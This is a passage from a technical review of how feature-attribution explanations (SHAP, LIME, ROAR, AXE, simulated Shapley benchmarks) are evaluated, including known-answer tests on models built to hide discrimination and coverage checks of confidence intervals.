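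Møller and colleagues openly assume that a good score on these curves is worth having. They sensibly varied the replacement during training so that the network could not exploit a single one, and the network also did well on other checks, including stability, which is some evidence in its favor. But its top faithfulness score is little evidence that the rankings are correct, because the network was trained to produce that score. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) warns that a search for the alterations that change the output most can drift away from describing how the model behaves.

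### Removing features and retraining

When deleting pixels sharply lowers a classifier's output, the cause may be lost information or an image unlike those the model was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to separate the two. The researcher deletes the pixels that the attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels carried information the model needed.

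A control experiment for ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) makes a strong case for retraining. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were replaced, the original model's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained model still reached 63.53%. Most of the original model's drop was therefore due to unfamiliar images. Under ROAR, the basic versions of popular attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

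A drawback of retraining is that the test now concerns a different model. Suppose the original model uses one of two duplicate columns and the attribution correctly names it. If someone deletes that column and retrains, the new model can use the other one and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend deleting features at several levels, so that accuracy falls sharply once all the copies are gone. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) argues that ROAR therefore measures a different kind of attribution from the deletion test, one that describes the data. But ROAR still does not isolate the features related to the outcome, because removing a suppressor variable hurts prediction with or without retraining.

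An attribution can also improve its ROAR score by losing all information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with two independent coin flips, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome equal to x₁. Depending on the model, the attribution names either x₁ or x₂ as the important feature, each half the time. When it names x₂, deleting x₂ leaves x₁ in place, and a retrained model is always right. If the attribution instead names x₁ every time, regardless of the model, the retrained model is always at chance, which is the best possible ROAR score. The example is artificial, since a model that relied on x₂ would be useless at predicting the outcome.

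Their experiments suggest that something similar happens with real images. Blurring a heat map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. The likely reason is the shape of the deleted region. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained models were right 71% of the time when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% of the time when a random rectangle of the same size was deleted, though neither deletion used any information about the model.

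Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained. Their evidence that ROAR could detect a bad ranking therefore came from data where the informative features were known.

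### AXE and the models built to hide discrimination

The metric that Rawal and colleagues propose avoids both altered inputs and retraining. They call it AXE, for ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation. Its premise is that the features an explanation ranks highly should be enough to predict the model's output on real cases. It works as follows:

1. Take one case and pick the n features with the largest absolute scores in its explanation.
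2. Reduce the dataset to those n columns.
3. Find the k cases closest to this one in the remaining columns, and predict its output from the model's outputs for those neighbours. The true outcomes play no part.
4. Check whether the prediction matches the model's actual output for this case.
5. Repeat for every case, each with its own choice of columns, and report the share of matches.

AXE has been compared with two metrics based on altered inputs. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds random noise to the top-ranked features and measures how far the output moves, so a larger gap is better. PGU does the same to the features ranked as unimportant, so a smaller gap is better. Both depend on the amount of noise. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive, and a case has x₁ = 2. A little noise never takes x₁ below zero, so PGI is 0 whether the explanation ranks x₁ or an irrelevant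 feature first. In an example of this kind, AXE scored the correct explanation about 1 and the wrong one about 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues also applied AXE to the four conflicting explanations of one patient's diabetes prediction, with n = 4 and k = 5. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. With five neighbours, the gap between SHAP and LIME is two patients. SHAP and LIME also disagree over the sign of BMI, which AXE cannot settle because it discards the signs in its first step.

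The main test concerns fairwashing, which means making a discriminatory model look fair. SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial inputs, so an attacker can build a model that behaves differently on them. The model uses a protected attribute such as sex or race to decide real cases, but switches to one or two harmless features, called foils, on the artificial inputs. As a result, SHAP and LIME attribute its decisions to a foil.

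Rawal and colleagues set up ten such cases with one lending dataset and two from criminal justice. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, some naming the protected attribute and others naming a foil. A metric passed if it gave the correct explanations a higher average score than the false ones. AXE passed all ten, with scores of 0.955 to 1.000 for the correct explanations and 0.680 to 0.765 for the foils. PGI failed three and PGU failed seven.

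The pass rule was lenient towards PGI. In two of the cases PGI passed, both on the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, explanations that named some other feature scored more than ten times as high as the correct ones. If the rule had also required the correct explanations to score higher than those, PGI would have failed at least five times, while AXE would still have passed every time.

This was a known-answer experiment on real records. The researchers knew the correct explanations because they had built the models to decide by the protected attribute. AXE can produce a score without a reference answer, but testing whether the score could be trusted required one. The test also favoured AXE, since a single feature determined every decision. If the output were instead the product of two independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, AXE with n = 1 would give an explanation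 naming either feature a score of about 0.5, the same as one naming pure noise.

A duplicate column causes more serious trouble. Suppose a lender's model decides by sex alone, and the code for each applicant's title always equals the code for their sex. A false explanation names the title. AXE then keeps only the title column, where the distances between applicants are the same as in the sex column. The neighbours and their votes are therefore the same, so the false explanation gets the same score as the true one.

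The problem can also occur without exact copies. AXE is calculated from the dataset, the model's outputs on it and the explanations, so an explanation gets the same AXE score for any two models that agree on every row, even if they use different columns. Conditional Shapley values have the same limitation. In their 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues write that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but this holds only if no other column carries the same information. The problem could not arise in the fairwashing test because the foils predicted the model's outputs much less well than the protected attribute did.

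Two of their own principles conflict when the data contain duplicate columns. The first is that explanations should differ between models that make similar predictions through different internal mechanisms. The second is that the evaluation should ignore how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Duplicate columns have the same value in every realistic input, so finding out which one the model uses by running it requires an unrealistic input.

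### Stability, agreement and split samples

Some checks compare attributions with one another. Stability is the idea that similar cases should get similar explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measure it as the change in the attributions φ after a small change ε in the input, relative to the change in the output:

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x+\varepsilon) - \phi(x) \rVert}{|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)| + \delta}$$

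The small constant δ prevents division by zero, and lower scores are better. A method that gave every patient the same attributions would score a perfect 0, while a correct attribution can score very badly. Suppose a model outputs x₂ if x₁ is above a threshold and x₃ otherwise. When x₂ and x₃ are both 1, pushing x₁ just over the threshold leaves the output at 1, but the output is now determined by x₂ instead of x₃. The attribution should therefore jump, which would worsen its stability score.

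A related check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and tests whether the attribution changes. Hama and colleagues describe earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some heat maps stayed nearly the same. This is a serious flaw, because such a map cannot depend on much that the model learned. Passing the check is only weak evidence that an attribution is correct, since a wrong one may change too.

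Researchers also compare a new method with an established one. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI lists several studies that use SHAP as the reference, usually because of its theoretical basis. Others treat agreement among many methods as a sign that the answer is reliable. The catalogue also cites Kumar and colleagues, who warn that methods may share the same biases. Two methods that estimate marginal Shapley values can agree perfectly and both be wrong for someone who wanted conditional ones. Agreement with SHAP also can't validate SHAP itself. Comparison is useful for the narrower purpose of measuring estimation error, by checking a fast approximation against a slower, more precise calculation of the same Shapley values.

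A split-sample consistency check needs only one attribution method. The researcher randomly divides the dataset into two halves, calculates feature importances on each and compares the results. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) reports this check for two methods on four public datasets. Both methods retrain models on different sets of features. The paper's own method averages each feature's contribution over many of the best-performing models, while LOCO leaves out one feature at a time. Consistency was measured as the angle between the two lists of importances, where 0 means the same proportions. Over five trials, the average angle was 0.517 for the paper's method and 0.717 for LOCO, although LOCO was slightly more consistent on the car dataset.

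De Marchi and colleagues argue that if two halves of a dataset give different answers, at least one answer must be wrong. Apart from sampling variation, this is true if the answers are meant to describe the process behind the data. It does not follow for SHAP, because models trained on different halves may rely on different features, so both attributions may be correct.

Agreement between the halves proves even less, because a method can be "consistently wrong", as De Marchi and colleagues note. A rule that gave every feature the same weight would have an angle of 0 on any dataset. More data would reduce random variation but not systematic error. De Marchi and colleagues say that consistency can only be interpreted alongside their simulations, where they knew the correct answer. But they then treat the smaller angle as support for their method's greater accuracy, which the real data cannot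 show.

### Expert judgement and the analyst study

Experts can be wrong about what a model has learned, and Picard and colleagues warn that people may find an explanation convincing even when it misrepresents the model. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions is more objective.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this for eight Shapley variants that differ in how they fill in unknown features. Their 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on health, credit, income and fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They judged whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

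The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that accuracy and confidence are the same as with no explanation, and that clarity is equal to the average for all the explanations.

| Variant | What replaces an unknown feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean | The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
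| Marginal | Values taken together from other cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from cases similar in the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases with a chosen prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

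No variant had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. If someone is right 80% of the time without an explanation, the highest odds ratio, 1.19, would raise this to about 83%, and the lowest, 0.76, would reduce it to about 75%. The 95% interval for the joint-marginal variant, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The model's accuracy mattered far more than the explanation. As the error in its risk score grew, participants became much less likely to decide correctly (odds ratio 0.19).

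Confidence rose clearly with the conditional, counterfactual and mean variants. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call the increase consistent, and all eight ratios are above 1, but those for the uniform and marginal variants could easily be due to chance. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions.

They then tested whether the standard metrics predicted what people thought of the explanations. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which many researchers assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. The zero variant had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating, and the filtered conditional variant had the best insertion score but the second-lowest clarity rating.

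These results measure usefulness, not correctness. A correct attribution may be useless to someone who can already see the model's risk score, and a reader's confidence doesn't show that an attribution is correct. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each variant, then compared the networks' output with slower KernelSHAP estimates of the same values. The two agreed on the most important feature 90% of the time for the zero variant, but only 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual variant, the two that raised confidence the most.

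## Simulations that test whether Shapley values are computed correctly

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked their neural networks against slower KernelSHAP estimates, but those estimates may also have been inaccurate. A simulation can provide the exact Shapley values. Researchers choose the model and the value function in advance, so any difference between an algorithm's output and the exact values is estimation error. This is the narrowest kind of known-answer experiment because it tests only the calculation.

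### Why conditional values need a known distribution

Researchers can check marginal Shapley values without a simulation. If they treat the rows of a dataset as the overall distribution, they can compute exact values by averaging the model's output over every row for each subset of features. With eight features and 1,000 rows, this takes about 254,000 model runs per case, which is practical for most models.

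Conditional values are harder to check. A dataset may contain only one patient who is 37 and has a glucose reading of 154, which is not enough to show how the other measurements vary among such patients. The same problem arises for every set of features, and a model with eight features requires 254 conditional distributions. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* points out that approximations can be very poor for combinations of values that are rare in the data, and with so many distributions to estimate, some are likely to be bad.

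Researchers who generate the features themselves can choose a distribution that avoids this problem. The usual choice is the multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Its parameters are the features' averages μ and a matrix Σ of their variances and covariances. When the features in S take the values x_S, the remaining features are also normal, with average and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\mid S} = \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

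The average shifts according to how far the known features are from their own averages. The variance shrinks when the known features carry information about the others.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The model is f = x₁, and the input to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1. If only x₂ is known, the mean of x₁ is 0.8, so v(2) = 0.8. The other values are v(none) = 0, v(1) = 1 and v(both) = 1. Feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its exact conditional Shapley value is the average, 0.6. Feature 2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4.

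An estimator that assumes independence sets v(2) to 0 and returns 1 and 0, which is wrong by 0.4 for each feature. One that estimates the correlation as 0.7 returns 0.65 and 0.35, which is wrong by 0.05 for each. These are errors only because the test uses the conditional value function. Values of 1 and 0 are correct under the marginal value function, which some researchers prefer because the model never uses x₂.

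For more complicated models, researchers draw samples from the known conditional distribution, run the model on them and average the outputs, using as many samples as they need for the precision they want. *DynSHAP* (2026) defines true values this way for models that predict survival from repeated measurements, with each feature at each time as a separate player. Its reference calculation differs from its estimation method only in sampling from the true distribution instead of a learned one. Comparing the two isolates the effect of learning the distribution, but a programming error in the shared code could affect both answers and go unnoticed. Small cases with answers worked out by hand, like the one above, help catch such errors.

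### An early benchmark and its score

In 2021, *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* introduced XAI-Bench, a library that generates data from known distributions and uses it to test attribution methods. One of its scores, GT-Shapley, is the correlation between a method's attributions and the true Shapley values. In one experiment, the model was a neural network and every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for dependent features, scored 0.93, while ordinary SHAP scored 0.81 and LIME scored 0.71.

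The experiment also showed that a faithfulness metric can be a misleading guide to Shapley values. The breakDown method had the worst GT-Shapley score (−0.13) but the best score (0.56) for monotonicity, a metric based on adding features in ranked order. Random attributions scored almost as high on monotonicity, at 0.53.

But correlation is a weak measure of accuracy because it ignores scale. Attributions ten times too large would still have a perfect correlation with the true values. Adding the same amount to every attribution would not change the correlation, even if it turned negative values positive. With only two features, any method that ranks them correctly has a correlation of 1, so the independence estimator would score perfectly with attributions of 1 and 0 when the true values are 0.6 and 0.4.

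XAI-Bench also offers simulated copies of real datasets. One imitates a dataset of Portuguese red wines that has 11 chemical measurements and a quality rating for each wine. The simulated measurements are normally distributed and have the same correlations as the real ones, and the ratings come from the most similar real wines. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the simulated and real distributions of individual measurements differed by 0.20 on average, which the XAI-Bench paper describes as a good fit. Yet Olsen and colleagues describe most of the real measurements as far from normal, with long tails of high values. Replacing these with normal measurements gives the simulation exact Shapley values but makes it less realistic, a trade-off the XAI-Bench paper acknowledges.

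### Which estimators came closest

Olsen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of ways to estimate conditional values. They grouped the methods by how they handle unknown features.

| Type of method | How it estimates the average output when only the features in S are known |
|---|---|
| Independence | Draws the unknown features from the whole dataset, ignoring the known ones |
| Empirical | Draws them from cases that resemble this one in the known features |
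| Parametric | Fits a standard family of distributions, such as the Gaussian, and draws from it |
| Generative | Learns the distribution with a flexible model, such as a neural network, and draws from it |
| Separate regression | Trains a new model for each set S to predict the original model's output |
| Surrogate regression | Trains a single model to do this for all sets |

The regression methods work because the conditional average is the best prediction under squared error. In the two-feature example, a regression that predicts x₁ from x₂ would have a slope of about 0.8, so at x₂ = 1 it would predict about 0.8, which is v(2).

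The main experiments used eight normal features. Neighbouring features had a correlation ρ of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the correlation fell to ρ² for features two places apart, ρ³ for three, and so on. The outcome was a known function of the features plus noise. The simplest function was linear, and the more complicated ones used cosines and interactions between pairs of features. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 cases and explained its predictions for another 250. They computed the true values by sampling from the known conditional distributions. With the 10,000 samples per set that they suggest, this takes about 2.5 million runs of the model for each case. Their error measure was the mean absolute error over the N = 250 cases and d = 8 features:

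$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\phi_j^{\text{true}}(x_i) - \hat\phi_j(x_i)\big|$$

Unlike a correlation, this is zero only if every attribution is exactly right.

When the features were independent, a generative method based on decision trees was often the most accurate, with the independence method close behind. When they were correlated, parametric methods were usually the most accurate. Generative methods usually came second at correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, and separate regression usually did at 0.9, especially with projection pursuit, a flexible method that adds up smooth curves. The independence method was often the worst at high correlations. The order hardly changed with 100 or 5,000 training cases, although the independence method did relatively better with 100, when the other methods had less data to learn the dependence from.

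Regression methods did best when they could represent the model they were explaining. Separate linear regression was the most accurate method for a linear model with correlated features, but did poorly when the model included products of features. Olsen and colleagues note that they tuned many of the regression methods but not the others, which gave the regressions an unfair advantage.

The parametric methods had a larger advantage because the data were normal, so the Gaussian method only had to estimate the averages and covariances. To see what happens when the data aren't normal, the researchers repeated the experiments with features from the Burr distribution, which is skewed and produces more extreme values. A parametric method that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, and a generative neural network called VAEAC was generally second. The Gaussian method did worse. Errors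 were often larger for extreme cases, which had few similar cases in the training data.

Olsen and colleagues recommend the independence method when features have little or no dependence, because it is simple. If the distribution is unknown and a regression is chosen over a generative method, they say the regression should have the same form as the model, such as a tree-based regression for a random forest. A Gaussian copula is a possible compromise, since it takes each feature's own distribution from the data and assumes normality only for the dependence between features.

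Speed also matters. In one experiment, the Gaussian method took about nine seconds per explanation. Projection pursuit regression was less accurate, but it explained all 250 predictions in half a second after less than two minutes of training.

### Carrying the comparison to real data

The mean absolute error requires the true Shapley values, so Olsen and colleagues used another score, MSE_v, on real datasets. It is the average squared difference between the model's output f(x) and the estimated value v̂(S), over all cases and all sets except the empty and full ones. Its justification is the identity

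$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v - \hat v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \hat v)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f - v)^2\big]$$

where v is the true conditional value. The last term is unknown but does not depend on the estimator, so the estimator with the lowest expected MSE_v also has the smallest squared error in its values.

In the two-feature example, the exact conditional values have an MSE_v of 0.18 and the independence method has 0.50. On real data, nobody could tell that 0.18 was the best possible score. Like the fidelity metrics that Rawal and colleagues analysed, MSE_v inherently favours one type of attribution, because an estimator that computed marginal values perfectly would still score 0.50. It can therefore rank estimators of conditional values, but it cannot show which of the two value functions to use.

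The score also doesn't determine how accurate the Shapley values are, because errors in v̂ can cancel out. If an estimator sets v(1) to 1.3 and v(2) to 1.1, both 0.3 too high, it still returns the correct Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.4. Olsen and colleagues used their simulations to check how much this matters in practice and found that MSE_v and the mean absolute error gave very similar rankings. This is reasonable evidence for using MSE_v where the truth is unknown.

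*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) added TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, to the comparison. TabPFN makes predictions on a new dataset without further training, so it can perform a separate regression for every set of features much faster than many earlier methods. In a repeat of one of the hardest Gaussian simulations, it was the best regression method, and it also beat the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. The parametric methods were still more accurate, but their accuracy fell markedly when Burr features replaced the Gaussian ones.

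The table shows MSE_v scores on three real datasets, where the models predict the age of abalone (a shellfish), the progression of diabetes and the quality of red wine. The TabPFN scores are for the version that was also trained on real data.

| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model explained | Projection pursuit | Linear | Random forest |
| Independence | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
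| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Separate random forest | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.129 |

The Gaussian method was usually among the best in the simulations with normal features, but it came close to the best score only for diabetes, where most features look roughly normal. Someone who had seen only those simulations would have chosen the wrong method for the other two datasets. The advice to match the regression to the model was more reliable, since projection pursuit did well on abalone and the random forest did well on wine.

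Olsen and Christensen write that where TabPFN is not the best method, it is only marginally worse. That seems to understate TabPFN's shortfall on the wine data. The separate random forest improved on the independence method's score by 0.074, while the best version of TabPFN improved on it by 0.016 and some versions did not improve on it at all.

### Testing confidence intervals

Anyone using an estimated importance also needs to know how precise it is. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. A simulation can check this because it provides the true value and many datasets from the same source. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops such intervals and tests them.

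The intervals are for a feature's importance over the whole dataset rather than for a single prediction. A feature's importance is how much learning its value reduces the variance of the model's output, averaged over the orders in which the features can be learned. In the two-feature example, the variance is 1 when neither feature is known, 0.36 when only x₂ is known and 0 when x₁ is known. Learning x₁ removes 1 if it comes first and 0.36 if it comes second, so its importance is 0.68. Learning x₂ removes 0.64 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its importance is 0.32.

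Gnasso fits a Gaussian copula to part of the data, draws the unknown features from it and estimates the importance on the remaining rows. The spread of the results across rows gives the standard error. The method splits the draws into two independent batches and multiplies the output's difference from one batch's average by its difference from the other's, because squaring the difference from a single noisy average would overstate the remaining uncertainty.

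The test model was 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and two other features had no effect on its output. When all five features were independent and each dataset had 500 rows, the intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With only 100 simulated datasets, that is consistent with the intended 95%. Gnasso then made x₁ and x₂ correlated. The features were still normally distributed, so the copula remained the right kind of dependence model.

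| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Intervals containing the true importance of x₁ | Intervals containing the true importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

More data made the problem worse. In a separate run with a correlation of 0.9, coverage for x₁ fell from 76% with 500 rows to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The reported standard error halved, which narrowed the intervals, but the actual spread of the estimates hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.46. Gnasso still calls the estimator consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the data grow, because its average error became very small. But consistency also requires the estimates to cluster more tightly around the true value, and these results do not show that.

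In another experiment, the method still fitted a Gaussian copula, but this was the wrong dependence model because x₁ and x₂ were much more strongly dependent at low values than at high ones. Coverage was 80% for x₁ and 88% for x₂. The estimates were on average 0.11 too low for x₁ and 0.09 too high for x₂. Gnasso proves an upper bound on the bias that a wrong copula can cause. The bound depends on how far the true dependence is from the closest one the chosen family can represent. More data cannot remove that gap, so the intervals would shrink around the wrong value.

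It is hard to say how much of the lost coverage came from the wrong copula, because the dependence in this experiment was about as strong as a normal correlation of 0.87, and the right copula had even lower coverage at 0.9. Coverage was also only 85% for one of the independent features that the model ignored, so the loss may not have been limited to the misspecified pair. A better test would compare a right and a wrong copula at the same strength of dependence.

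Intervals with poor coverage can still show that an importance is not zero. In an experiment with the model 2x₁ + x₃ and a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₂, the true conditional importance of x₂ was 1.28, although the model did not use x₂. All 60 intervals for x₂ excluded zero, but only 70% contained 1.28.

Gnasso applied the method to Californian house prices and found that all eight features were statistically significant. Nobody can check the intervals' coverage on this data, because the true importances are unknown. The features include the total rooms, bedrooms, people and households in a district, which are probably strongly correlated because they all tend to rise with the district's size. In the simulations, the intervals were too narrow when features were strongly correlated. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group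 of correlated features, or estimating the standard error by resampling.

### Exact answers about a poor model

A good result in one of these tests shows that an algorithm estimates the chosen Shapley values to a measured accuracy, for models and data like those in the simulation. It applies only to the parts of the calculation that the researchers tested. For example, Olsen and colleagues evaluated every set of features, so their results do not include the extra error that arises when a model has too many features to do this and the software must use a sample of sets.

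Such a test does not depend on the quality of the model. Olsen and colleagues explained three models of the same data, with mean squared errors of 1.32, 3.67 and 7.36. Noise in the data made 1 the lowest possible error. The estimators ranked quite similarly for all three models, because the reference answer described the trained model rather than the process that generated the data.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, make this distinction explicit. They write ψ for a feature's true importance in the population, φ for the importance implied by the trained model, and φ̂ for the estimate:

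$$\psi - \hat\phi = \underbrace{(\psi - \phi)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(\phi - \hat\phi)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

A test with a fixed model measures only the second term. In the two-feature example, suppose the outcome is actually x₂, but the trained model uses the correlated feature x₁ instead. For the input (1, 1), a perfect model would have conditional Shapley values of 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂. An algorithm that returns 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂ for the trained model has no estimation error and passes the test, even though it ranks the features in the wrong order for anyone who wants to know what determines the outcome.

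## Simulations that use models whose workings are known

Tests of estimation error check how accurately a method computes Shapley values for a given model, which puts methods that estimate something else at a disadvantage. To compare SHAP with methods like LIME or gradients, researchers have often written the model themselves and taken the reference answer from its formula.

In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2020) proposed an early version of this idea, in which artificial classifiers are generated so that the reason behind each decision is known by design. At the time, explanation methods were commonly checked by how well they reproduced the model's decisions, but Guidotti objected that a method can reproduce a decision while giving the wrong reasons for it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who include Guidotti, describe the artificial classifiers as systems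 of rules rather than trained models. Such classifiers can therefore test only methods that use solely a model's inputs and outputs, such as KernelSHAP.

Even when a model's formula is known, a feature's contribution can be defined in more than one way. For tabular data, Guidotti used each feature's gradient. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, object that a gradient can have the opposite sign to the contribution. Suppose a risk score falls by 2 for every weekly hour of exercise, the average person exercises for 5 hours, and one patient exercises for 1 hour. The gradient is −2, but exercising 4 hours less than average raises this patient's score by 8. A method that correctly returned +8 would appear to have the wrong sign when compared with the gradient.

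### A model's additive terms

Carmichael and Scheirer instead use models that are sums of separate terms, such as x₁² + 3x₂x₃. The reference answer is the value of each term. KernelSHAP scores features rather than terms, so it has no single score to compare with 3x₂x₃. The researchers' algorithm, MatchEffects, links each term to the features it contains and compares totals within each linked group. Here, it compares the score for x₁ with the first term, and the sum of the scores for x₂ and x₃ with the second. Shapley values measure differences from the average output, so the researchers add back the average value of the terms before making these comparisons.

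Exact marginal Shapley values always pass this test, so any error in SHAP's score is estimation error. They pass because of Shapley's conditions. Linearity allows each term to be treated as a separate game, the dummy condition gives zero to any feature outside the term, and efficiency makes the remaining shares add up to the term's value minus its average.

For the main experiment in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. The features were independent, some were unused, and the interactions involved two or three features. They compared KernelSHAP with SHAPR, LIME and two other methods. KernelSHAP came closest to the reference, but every method got worse as the formulas gained more features, more interactions and more features per interaction.

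KernelSHAP explained 91% of the formulas, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. The other runs failed on invalid inputs or ran out of memory or time. The large formulas that LIME could handle were simpler ones, which made it appear to improve as the number of features grew. KernelSHAP's lead is more convincing because it came from a wider range of formulas.

KernelSHAP's decline on larger formulas is due more to the software's settings than to Shapley values. With 1,024 features, KernelSHAP can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, and the researchers mostly used default settings. A larger sample would probably have reduced the error, but it would have taken longer.

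Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models on real data, including Boston house prices and small images of handwritten digits. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are in the same proportions. KernelSHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the tabular datasets and 0.049 on the digits. SHAPR's was 0.111 and 0.209 for the two Boston models, which Carmichael and Scheirer found surprising. But SHAPR estimates conditional values, which share credit among correlated features, while the reference contributions come from the model's terms, so even a perfect version of SHAPR would have shown some error on the Boston data. This difference can't explain SHAPR's errors on the random formulas, where the features were independent and the two kinds of Shapley value were the same.

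The matching also limits what a good score can show. With the model x₁² + 3x₂x₃, a method could give x₂ all the credit for the second term and x₃ none without lowering its score. In one of Carmichael and Scheirer's own examples, x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, both features belong to one group, so any method whose attributions add up to the right total gets a perfect score. They separately report how closely the terms match individual features, with 1 being a perfect match. This measure was 0.98 for KernelSHAP on the Boston data but 0.5 on the digits, where every term combined two pixels. The digit result therefore does not show how KernelSHAP divided the credit within each pair.

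### Unit tests for attribution methods

In software engineering, a unit test checks one small piece of behaviour in isolation. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to attribution. They pair each simulated tabular dataset with a small neural network whose weights they set by formula rather than by training.

DFKI notes that most tests on simulated data train a model and assume that it follows the intended rule if its predictions are accurate. Lee and colleagues reject that assumption because a trained network may predict just as well by following a different rule (the Rashomon effect). They argue that a reference answer derived from the data can be trusted only if the model was built to match it. With such a model, training cannot be the cause of a wrong attribution.

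The table shows the mean squared error of three methods against the reference answers. The first number in each cell is for the handcrafted network, and the second is for a network trained on the same data. "Shapley sampling" averages each feature's contribution over random orderings of the features.

| Behaviour tested | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.003 |
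| One feature cancels another | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.175 / 0.060 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.084 |
| A value of zero matters | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.000 / 0.345 |
| True if all features are true | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
| True if any feature is true | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.000 / 0.034 |

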